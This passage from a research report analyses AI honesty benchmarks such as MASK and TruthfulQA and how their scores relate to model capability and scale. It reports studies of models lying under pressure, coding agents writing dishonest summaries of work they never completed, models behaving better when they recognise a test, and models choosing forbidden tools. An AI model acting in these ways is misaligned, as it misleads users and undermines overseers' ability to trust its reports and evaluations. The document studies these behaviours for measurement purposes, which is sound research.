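Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them, so the automated result is wrong about one time in seven. Average scores are more dependable than single results. Four groups of researchers obtained honesty scores between 52% and 55% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

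### How evasions and missing beliefs affect the score

The honesty score is the percentage of items on which the model does not lie, or 1 − P(lie). Evasive replies and items on which the model has no stable belief therefore count the same as honest replies, so a model too weak to answer consistently can look honest. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 86.9% but makes an honest statement on only 13.9% of items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a lower score, 73.4%, even though it makes an honest statement on 47.6% of items.

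Alibaba's seven Qwen 2.5 models show the effect within one family. This table uses Ren's published results. "Neither" covers both evasions and missing beliefs, and the honest share is honest statements as a percentage of honest statements and lies combined.

| Parameters | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 51% | 20.8% |
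| 1.5 billion | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 73.1% | 49% | 28.8% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 66.2% | 48% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 61.0% | 43% | 51.6% |
| 14 billion | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 52.3% | 36% | 64.4% |
| 32 billion | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 56.1% | 40% | 63.7% |
| 72 billion | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 50.8% | 32% | 66.0% |

The honesty score falls by 34 points from the smallest model to the largest, but much of the fall comes from the "neither" column. If the largest model's answers had landed in that column as often as the smallest model's, it would have scored about 79% with the same honest share. The honest share still falls, from 51% to 32%, so the larger models do lie more often when they take a clear position. However, the smallest model's 51% is not evidence of honesty, because a model whose statements had nothing to do with its beliefs would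 also match them about half the time on yes-or-no propositions.

The correlation between honesty and knowledge can change sign depending on how honesty is measured. Across the 32 models in Ren's full table, accuracy correlates −0.70 with the honesty score and −0.54 with the honest share, but 0.21 with the percentage of explicitly honest statements (95% interval −0.15 to 0.52). Models without stable beliefs also have both low accuracy and fewer chances to lie, so these two quantities are linked by construction. A study should therefore report honest statements, lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately.

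MASK also misses some lies because it checks only one proposition per item. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a model that was pressured to hide what a church's staff knew about a rodent problem. The model did not lie about that, but it invented other details, such as the claim that the church was working with pest control. The paper considers these missed lies less serious when researchers use MASK to compare models, since real differences between models should still be visible.

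### Honesty and scale

Ren and colleagues compared 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but scored lower on honesty. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for the honesty score.

With 27 models, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from about −0.80 to −0.28. This interval assumes the models are independent, but 21 of the 32 models in the full table belong to the Llama or Qwen families. If the 27 models provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval would run from −0.89 to 0.05.

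The result also weakens under stricter checks. When Ren and colleagues left out the items on which a model had no belief, the correlation was still negative but smaller. They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. This measure showed no correlation with compute when items without a belief were again left out. In an online summary, Ren and colleagues write that they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it falls.

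The negative correlation may be partly due to how Scale AI collected the items. The prompt writers tested their pressure prompts on seven models as they developed them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Prompts that worked on these models may work less well on very small ones, which would make small models look more honest.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) provides a partly independent check by testing 18 models on the same public benchmark. Among open models, accuracy usually rose with size, but honesty had no consistent trend.

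| Model | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 52.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 51.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 52.3% | 62.1% |

Shanghai AI Lab's score for Llama 3.1 8B is doubtful, because Ren and colleagues obtained 76.5% for the same model, while the two studies agree within two points on the larger Llama models. With Ren's figure, honesty would fall and then rise as Llama 3.1 gets larger. Shanghai AI Lab's published formula excludes evasive replies, but most of its scores are close to Ren's 1 − P(lie), which includes them. Excluding evasive replies from Ren's data would lower Llama 3.1 405B's score from 71% to about 44%.

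Shanghai AI Lab's table has 21 configurations, with some models listed both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Among the 15 open configurations, honesty and accuracy correlate at −0.41. Adding the six commercial ones changes the correlation to 0.31, mainly because Anthropic's Claude models score well on both. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached 93.5% for honesty and 85.4% for accuracy. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the sign depends on which developers are in the sample.

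Reasoning had no consistent effect either. Shanghai AI Lab found Claude 3.7 Sonnet less honest with reasoning (69.0%) than without it (74.2%), while Scale Labs found it more honest with reasoning (82.1%) than without it (72.3%) on the private items.

### Results for newer models

Developers' own reports from 2026 include honesty scores far above those of most models in Ren's study. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives MASK scores of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, so newer and more capable models can also be more honest.

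The trend then reversed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model outperforms Mythos 5 on most capability tests but is less honest on MASK than every Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to, it more often wrote that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning text, the model called these claims false but low-harm, so greater knowledge could not have prevented them.

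The scores from Elon Musk's company xAI are harder to compare because it changed the test along the way.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | original MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | original MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | original MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | obvious role-play not counted |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | obvious role-play not counted |

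xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that honesty training reduced lying, yet Grok 4.1 lied more than Grok 4 on the same test. The comparison may have been with an earlier version of Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then reports a large improvement on Grok 4, but repeats the 43% from the original test. Either the modification did not affect Grok 4's score or xAI compared results from two versions. The near-zero rates for the later models do not show a sudden jump in honesty, because xAI published no score for them under the old grading.

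Other 2026 reports also show large differences between models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

Researchers have also changed the honesty of existing models directly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it answered and raised its honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update to Shanghai AI Lab's report, four open models became more dishonest on MASK after further training on medical, mathematical or programming answers that contained errors. Subtle errors often increased dishonesty as much as severe ones.

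A 28-point gain in one unchanged model is almost as large as the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models. Whether honesty rises or falls with capability across a set of models may therefore depend mostly on which developers trained for honesty, and scale alone does not appear to produce it.

### What other honesty tests capture

MASK covers explicit lies under pressure. Other tests that developers report under the heading of honesty measure different things.

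| Test | What it compares | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | a statement under pressure and a neutral answer | evasions and missing beliefs |
| Sycophancy | answers with and without a user's wrong opinion | uncertainty about the right answer |
| Calibration | stated confidence and actual accuracy | ability to judge one's own knowledge |
| Hallucination | answers and facts, with abstaining allowed | amount of knowledge |
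| Reports of own conduct | what a model says it did and what it did | ability to keep track of the task |

In a typical sycophancy test, a user asks which element is missing from a list of those in sodium bicarbonate and says they think it is nitrogen. The correct answer is hydrogen. A model that answers nitrogen may be dishonestly contradicting its own belief to please the user, or it may have been honestly unsure and taken the user's suggestion as evidence. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that offer new evidence.

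Calibration tests ask the model to give a confidence level with each answer. xAI sorts the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and computes

calibration error = √(Σ (n_b/N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)²)

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. A model that always claims 90% confidence but gets 40% right has an error of 0.5. A model that claims 40% every time and gets 40% right has an error of zero, even though it cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. A poor score can also come from sincere overconfidence, so calibration is closer to self-knowledge than to honesty.

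Hallucination tests check whether a model makes up answers. Many penalize wrong answers to discourage guessing. AA-Omniscience, which Anthropic uses, subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and gives zero for abstaining. A model with 70% right, 20% wrong and 10% unanswered gets 0.50, and so does one with 55% right, 5% wrong and 40% unanswered. The net score doesn't distinguish the first model's greater knowledge from the second's greater caution. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, at 0.57.

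Tests of how a model reports its own work depend less on general knowledge, because the evidence is in the record of what it just did. For example, a coding agent might claim that its program passed every test when it never ran them. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1% on MASK, so a model can resist most pressure to state falsehoods about the world and still misreport its own work. However, a false report can be an honest mistake if the model has lost track of a long task.

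Scores on these tests can move in opposite directions when a developer updates a model. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models and falsely claimed to have finished a task less often, but its MASK score fell. On one of xAI's two sycophancy tests, the rate at which users' wrong suggestions changed the model's answers fell from 7% for Grok 4 to 4% for Grok 4.20. Results on the other, which compares replies to users with opposite opinions, barely changed (36% and 35%).

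None of these tests measures how skilfully a model deceives. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as imposters in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were among the most honest on MASK but won about as often as the average model. The researchers treat the comparison as exploratory and do not claim that MASK predicts deceptive ability.

### Objections to the method

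Critics can object that a model might answer consistently without believing the answer, because it might only be repeating a familiar sentence from its training data. Ren and colleagues reply that related questions test more than repetition. They also cite research on the internal workings of models, including a study in which a model trained on moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board. In their own data, larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

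Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after each reply and with the pressure removed, whether it had told the truth. Its answers agreed with MASK's classification in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. But about two thirds of those cases were lies, so a model that always said it had lied would have agreed 67% of the time. The result still supports the method, but less strongly than the 83.6% agreement would on its own.

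For many purposes, the word "belief" is not essential. If a model gives one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when its task is to sell something, users cannot rely on the second answer, whatever is happening inside the model. In 27% of Scale's private items, the prompt supplies the relevant fact, so the researchers do not need to establish a belief. However, the method can miss dishonesty. A model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure counts as honest, even if it has learned the correct answer. A model with the strategic delusion that *Honesty and Its Limits* describes would also pass.

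Another objection is that a model playing a role under instruction is not lying, just as an actor who says false lines on stage deceives nobody. In most of MASK's categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts directly instruct the model to take a position against its beliefs, and in the disinformation category about half do. xAI accepts the objection, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* does not count replies in which the model is obviously playing a role.

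Ren and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by excluding fictional and silly scenarios and choosing texts that could mislead a real audience, such as press statements and grant proposals. The comparison with an actor fails for a false press statement because its readers do not know about the instructions behind it. The comparison is more convincing when the only reader is the person who requested the text and knows that it is false. Researchers could report these two cases separately, and also separate lies that a model tells on instruction from those it tells on its own initiative. A low honesty score when a model lies on instruction may reflect obedience, which developers might correct differently.

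Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites evidence that models do this without prompting and that the effect grows with scale. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 mentioned in 9% of cases that it might be in a test, and xAI notes that the model may have suspected this more often without writing it down. Ren and colleagues tried to make their scenarios realistic and avoided stock names such as "ABC Company", which suggest an artificial exercise.

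If larger models recognise tests more often, they should look more honest than they are. Test recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the negative correlation between honesty and compute in Ren's study, but it could inflate the high scores of 2026 models. Developers may also have trained on the public items, which have been online since 2025 and are still used by Anthropic. Scale AI's private items guard against this, but a model could still recognise the style of the test.

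## Estimating how truthfulness and safety scores load on the general factor

A model's safety score can improve because its developer made it safer or because it became more capable overall. To see how much general capability could explain, researchers estimate each model's capability from other tests and correlate those estimates with the models' safety scores.

### The procedure

1. Choose capability benchmarks, leaving out every test meant to measure truthfulness, honesty or another safety property.
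2. Standardize the scores, find the first principal component and calculate each model's position on it. This is the capability score.
3. Orient each safety score so that higher means safer. An attack success rate, for example, becomes an attack failure rate.
4. Correlate each safety score with the capability score across the models, usually by rank.
5. Resample whole model families to get an interval, then repeat the analysis with an adjustment for model size or release date.

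Skipping step 1 inflates the correlation. Suppose three capability tests correlate 0.6 with one another and 0.3 with a safety test. The safety test then correlates 0.35 with the first component of the three capability tests. If the analyst includes the safety test when computing the first component, the correlation rises to 0.54.

If a battery includes many safety tests, its first component can measure safety instead of capability. Suppose four capability tests correlate 0.6 with one another, eight refusal tests also correlate 0.6 with one another, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The refusal tests produce an eigenvalue of 5.2 and the capability tests one of 2.8. The first component therefore consists entirely of refusal, and an analyst who called it capability would be ranking models by their refusal scores.

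The correlation in step 4 only approximates a loading, because the capability score is an estimate of the general factor. With one factor, the expected correlation is the safety test's loading multiplied by the score's correlation with the factor. For k capability tests with a common correlation r, the score's correlation with the factor is √(kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)). This is 0.98 for twelve tests that correlate 0.675, so an observed correlation of 0.81 implies a loading of about 0.83. For three tests that correlate 0.5, the score's correlation with the factor is only 0.87.

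In a model with several correlated factors, a loading is a regression weight with the other factors held constant, and it can exceed 1. Burnell and colleagues report that TruthfulQA loads 1.03 on their reasoning factor and −0.15 on comprehension. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) instead finds that TruthfulQA loads most strongly on a separate factor for resisting misconceptions. But varimax, the paper's preferred rotation, can spread a general ability over several factors, so TruthfulQA could still correlate highly with capability.

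### The first large application

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied steps 1 to 4 to dozens of safety tests. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately. All had downloadable weights, and they ranged from Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Falcon with 180 billion. The capability score came from twelve benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reasoning. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance in benchmark scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models.

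| Test | What a high score means | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral judgements | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | picks the truth over a popular misconception | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | writes replies that a judge model rates highly | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | answers correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.84 | 0.77 |
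| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | does not prefer stereotyped sentences | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | does not guess from stereotypes | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | does less harm in text adventure games | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.66 | −0.67 |
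| WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.91 | −0.89 |

Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.40 low, and pairs of their capability benchmarks correlate 0.675 on average in chat models. But a single test usually correlates more strongly with a composite than with another single test, so it is fairer to compare TruthfulQA with the 12 benchmarks' own correlations with the capability score, which average 0.83. By that standard, TruthfulQA, at 0.81, still looks like one more capability benchmark. It nearly matches MMLU, at 0.83, even though MMLU helps determine the score.

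These estimates are imprecise because the samples are small. If the 26 chat models were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA and −0.84 to −0.38 for sycophancy. For each of the three bias tests with weak correlations, the interval includes zero. Eight of the 26 models belong to the Qwen 1.5 family, so the true intervals are wider.

Using base models does not markedly change the results for the ethics and truthfulness tests. Ren's team says the same of the results overall, but the correlations for two bias tests change sign, and the correlation for jailbreaks is far more negative among base models. Base models have no refusal training for a jailbreak to defeat, so a more capable one may just be better at producing the harmful text.

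The study also cannot separate capability from scale. Among chat models with compute estimates, TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.83 with training compute. Compute ranks models in almost the same order as the capability score does, with a correlation of 0.965 for base models. If that correlation is about as high for chat models, adjusting for compute would leave a correlation of only about 0.1 between TruthfulQA and capability. That figure would be very imprecise because so little variation in capability would remain.

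### How scoring changes the TruthfulQA result

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version a model picks one answer, and in the other version it writes a sentence or two for a judge model to grade.

| Scoring | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Written answer is true | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Written answer is informative | −0.49 | 0.23 |
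| Truth score × informativeness score | 0.50 | 0.73 |

A model that replies "I have no comment" says nothing false. Some chat models may give such replies more often than others regardless of capability, which would explain why the correlation falls to 0.33 when only truth counts and recovers to 0.73 when answers must also be informative. Any claim that truthfulness tracks capability therefore has to include the scoring method as well as the test.

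None of these versions isolates honesty, because a sincere mistake costs a model as much as a lie.

### Why two calibration scores disagree

The choice of score matters even more for calibration. On MMLU, Ren's team compared the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error described earlier with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. They reversed both so that higher meant better. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the reversed Brier score and 0.201 for the reversed RMS error.

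The reason is visible in the simple case of answers that are right or wrong. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among answers given with confidence c, of which a fraction a are right, the average of (c − Y)² is c² − 2ca + a. Rearranging gives

Brier score = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, contains only the accuracy.

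| Hypothetical model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Strong, overconfident | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weak, calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The overconfident model gets a better Brier score than the calibrated weak one because ten points of miscalibration add only 0.01, while the difference in accuracy accounts for 0.15. Across models of very different ability, the Brier score therefore mostly measures accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept it for comparing calibration methods on one model but recommend the RMS error for comparing models.

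The RMS calibration error they recommend doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose one model is certain of half its answers, all of them correct, and gives the rest a confidence of 50%, with half of those correct. Another model also gets 75% right overall but always states 75% confidence. Both have an RMS error of zero, but only the first model's confidence helps users tell which answers to doubt. Only the refinement term reflects this difference, at 0.125 for the first model and 0.188 for the second. On other datasets, the RMS measure is also less independent of accuracy. In chat models, the correlation was 0.39 on medical questions and 0.48 on a test of physical common sense, which is above the researchers' own threshold for "low".

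Newer forecasting scores also follow capability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 models on probabilistic forecasts about simulated worlds and compared nine scores with Epoch AI's index of overall capability. All nine rank correlations were in the direction of more capable models forecasting better.

### Knowledge and propensity

Ren's team suggests that the ethics results may differ because knowledge of what is right rises with capability, while propensities do not. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what a model tends to do. The team warns against relying on this distinction without measuring whether it holds.

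Most of their other results fit this pattern. SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, correlates 0.72 with capability in chat models, and Winogender, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns, correlates 0.76. WMDP also fits once we account for its reversed scoring, because more capable models know more about weapons, as they do about everything else. Correlations for propensities vary widely, even within one benchmark. On CybersecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, the correlation is 0.40 for the rate of safe responses in one part and −0.86 for the rate of safe suggestions in another. Describing the correlations for behaviour as "near zero or negative" is therefore only roughly right, and their range is too wide to predict the correlation for a new test.

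Some knowledge tests also fit poorly. In HaluEval, scores for recognising invented content correlate with capability at 0.89 for dialogues but only 0.18 for question answering. Scores on the deontology part of ETHICS correlate with capability at 0.39.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check on 53 chat models from 31 families in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They kept 48 of 56 benchmarks, dropping those that separated the models poorly or had formatting problems. Tests labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse.

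Two of their bias tests show why such correlations can arise. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong, although the text gives no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts from a person's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and is penalised if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality can therefore do worse, and this score has a strong negative correlation with knowledge.

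The second case complicates the simple pattern, because more knowledge can lower a safety score as well as raise it. For a new test, it helps to ask whether more knowledge or reasoning would change a model's score if its intentions stayed the same.

### What a high or low correlation can show

A measure can correlate highly with capability and still be useful for safety. Someone who relies on a model for medical information benefits from true answers, whether they come from honesty or from knowledge. WMDP matters for safety because it is almost entirely a test of knowledge.

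A correlation across models is also little evidence of what happens when a developer changes one of them. A correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance in TruthfulQA scores unexplained, so equally capable models can still have considerably different scores. If new training raises a model's TruthfulQA score and leaves its capability score unchanged, that gain is real. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a bigger model is an easier way to raise the score. They also argue that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling will not fix. This is a sensible argument about research priorities, but it does not show that a correlated score is useless to someone choosing a model.

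Range restriction can lower these correlations too. If capability varied half as much as in Ren's sample and nothing else changed, the correlation of 0.81 would fall to about 0.57. A safety test can therefore look more independent of capability simply because researchers ran it only on frontier models.

Low correlations are harder to interpret, because noise produces them too. Suppose two equivalent versions of a safety test correlate only 0.25 with each other. A true correlation of 0.8 with capability then appears as 0.8 × √0.25, or 0.4. Researchers can check for this by splitting the test's questions into random halves and correlating the two sets of scores. A low correlation is also hard to interpret when models barely differ on the test. Ren's team found that MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, and that most models scored near 100% on MoralChoice, another ethics test.

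The problem can also lie in the capability measure or in the number of models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scored 14 models on epistemic honesty, with results from 0.31 to 0.81, and measured capability by asking for facts stated in a document. The models answered 99.2% of these questions correctly. With only zero to five errors per model, the researchers chose not to test the correlation between capability and honesty. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between models' initial tendency to agree and how often they gave in to pressure was −0.16, but with six models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.75.

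### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

The newer evidence on hallucination depends on whether a test rewards knowing more or admitting ignorance. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions. They define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct, so it describes what a model does when it lacks the answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. The researchers conclude that a model's position on a general intelligence index does not reliably predict its factual reliability.

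The split persists in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision which dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Developers' choices seem to explain much of the difference in how often models guess. Li found that on questions too obscure for the models, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the small GPT-5 models. General capability could hardly explain this gap, since the small models did better than the full-sized model that preceded them.

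Scale helps with hallucinations that better knowledge or reasoning would prevent. *KGHaluBench* (2026) separates failures to recognise the subject of a question from errors of detail. Recognition failures fell from 55% in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% in larger commercial models, while errors of detail fell by only about a quarter. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with requests for code that could not exist. The correlation between hallucination rate and log parameter count was −0.71 when the request was impossible in theory, and −0.47 (not statistically significant) when it involved a plausible but nonexistent software package or similar item.

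The rate at which the best models invent packages has also barely changed over time. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), the best of five recent models invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned. In the earlier study that the paper repeats, the best model was GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59%.

The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy is negative in some tests and positive in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the early finding that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, which agrees with Ren's −0.67. But *BrokenMath* (2025) asked 11 models to prove false theorems and found that those better at mathematics were less likely to comply. The correlation between mathematical ability and resistance was 0.68, with a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.91. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small vision-language models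 rate how well descriptions matched pictures, and found a correlation of 0.96 between resistance and log size, though across only about six models.

Ability helps on tests that present a false theorem, because a model has to detect the error before it can object. On tests where a user mentions an opinion and asks for the model's own, greater ability may only help the model infer what the user wants to hear. This difference would explain the change of sign, but the newer tests were also run on newer models, and no study has given both kinds of test to the same models.

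Broader surveys of sycophancy show no clear improvement as models advance. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how 102 models respond to people describing a decision and found no significant trend by release date since 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, whose failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An instruction to put accuracy first lowered the rate in all eight, even though such an instruction does not make a model more capable.

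Some tests measure a mix of ability and willingness, so their scores can correlate positively or negatively with capability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) ranked 15 models by several measures of persuasiveness, whose correlations with capability ranged from 0.90 for changing opinions on subjective matters to −0.57 for arguing false claims. The latter correlation was negative because more capable models more often declined to argue for falsehoods, not because they were worse at it.

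*PropensityBench* (2025) is designed to keep ability from affecting its safety scores. It gives a model a safe tool and an explicitly forbidden one that would complete the same task, then makes the safe one fail repeatedly. Using the forbidden tool requires no skill, so the choice reflects the model's inclination. Safety scores on this test correlated only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

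The newer results support a narrower version of the original pattern, in which scores rise with capability when a model needs knowledge or reasoning to behave well. Scores that depend only on a model's disposition to behave well vary with the developer and the test. MASK's negative correlation with compute and the high scores of some later models also suggest this.

### Whether the loading of honesty changes with scale

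The report's two questions meet here, because the relation between honesty and capability might itself differ between small and large models. The equation for changing loadings can be adapted to test this:

h_i = ν + αs_i + κs_i² + λg_i + γs_i g_i + e_i

Here h_i is the honesty score of model i, s_i is its log parameter count or log training compute, and g_i is its capability relative to other models of that scale, estimated from capability tests alone. The slope of honesty on capability is λ + γs. If λ is 0.2 and γ is −0.3 per tenfold increase in parameters, the slope is 0.2 at the reference size, where more capable models are more honest, and −0.1 at ten times that size, where they are less honest.

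The coefficient α measures how honesty changes with model size, which is separate from how honesty relates to capability among models of equal size. Honesty could fall steadily with size, giving a negative α, while that relation stayed the same. Ren's and MASK's correlations combine the two effects because their samples mix models of different sizes.

The honesty score has to exclude knowledge, or the test will give a false result. In the earlier formula, the truthfulness rate is ah + (1 − a)(1 − h), where a is accuracy and h is honesty. This equals (1 − h) + a(2h − 1), so the slope of truthfulness on accuracy is 2h − 1. If honesty is 0.9 in small models and 0.6 in large ones, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The loading of truthfulness would therefore change with scale even if honesty were unrelated to accuracy within each size group.

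A sound test would use questions that all the models can answer correctly, or record each model's beliefs separately from its statements, as MASK does, with evasions and missing beliefs as their own categories. It would include several model sizes from each developer, because otherwise a developer that trains for honesty and releases only large models could produce the whole effect. It would also need about 36 independent models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the correlation from −0.6 to zero, or about 167 for a change from −0.3 to zero.

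As of late 2026, no published study appears to have run this test. Krakauer compared periods using only capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it. Their main findings held in both groups, but none of their seven safety categories is honesty.

The nearest result concerns a different behaviour, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that this behaviour correlated −0.44 with knowledge scores across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.07 across 19 newer ones. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives p of about 0.11, so chance could explain it.

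Desai's team has published its scores, so other researchers could run MASK's public questions on the same 53 models. Splitting the models by size would leave about 26 in each group, enough to detect only a very large change in correlation, such as from −0.6 to about 0.13. A convincing test would need several times as many models, from developers who differ in how they train for honesty.

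## Checking whether safety measures share a factor of their own

A good result on one safety test is evidence of safety in general only if scores on different safety tests share a factor besides capability, such as a tendency to behave well. Researchers can look for such a factor by removing the effect of capability from the scores and correlating what remains.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

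The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the logic of this check in 1959. Two tests of the same trait should correlate even if they use different methods (convergent evidence), and tests of different traits should correlate less, even if they use the same method (discriminant evidence).

Suppose researchers test whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they admit mistakes, running each test both in a chat and in an agent task. If the two refusal tests correlate at 0.7 but correlate at only 0.1 with the tests of admitting mistakes, refusal is probably a separate trait from admitting mistakes. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, one safety trait could explain them all. If the two chat tests correlate with each other but not with the agent tests, the scores mostly reflect the format.

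A partial rank correlation removes the effect of capability. The analyst ranks the models on both safety tests and on capability, then fits a straight line to predict each safety rank from the capability rank. The remainder is the actual rank minus the predicted one. The table shows this calculation for five invented models.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test A | Rank on test B | Remainder A | Remainder B |
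|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The two tests correlate 0.7, and each correlates 0.8 with capability. The remainders correlate only 0.17, so most of the agreement between the tests came from capability. A formula gives the same result without the remainders:

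partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Here C is capability, and the calculation is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.17. The adjustment removes only the abilities that the capability tests measure.

### Results from four agent-safety benchmarks

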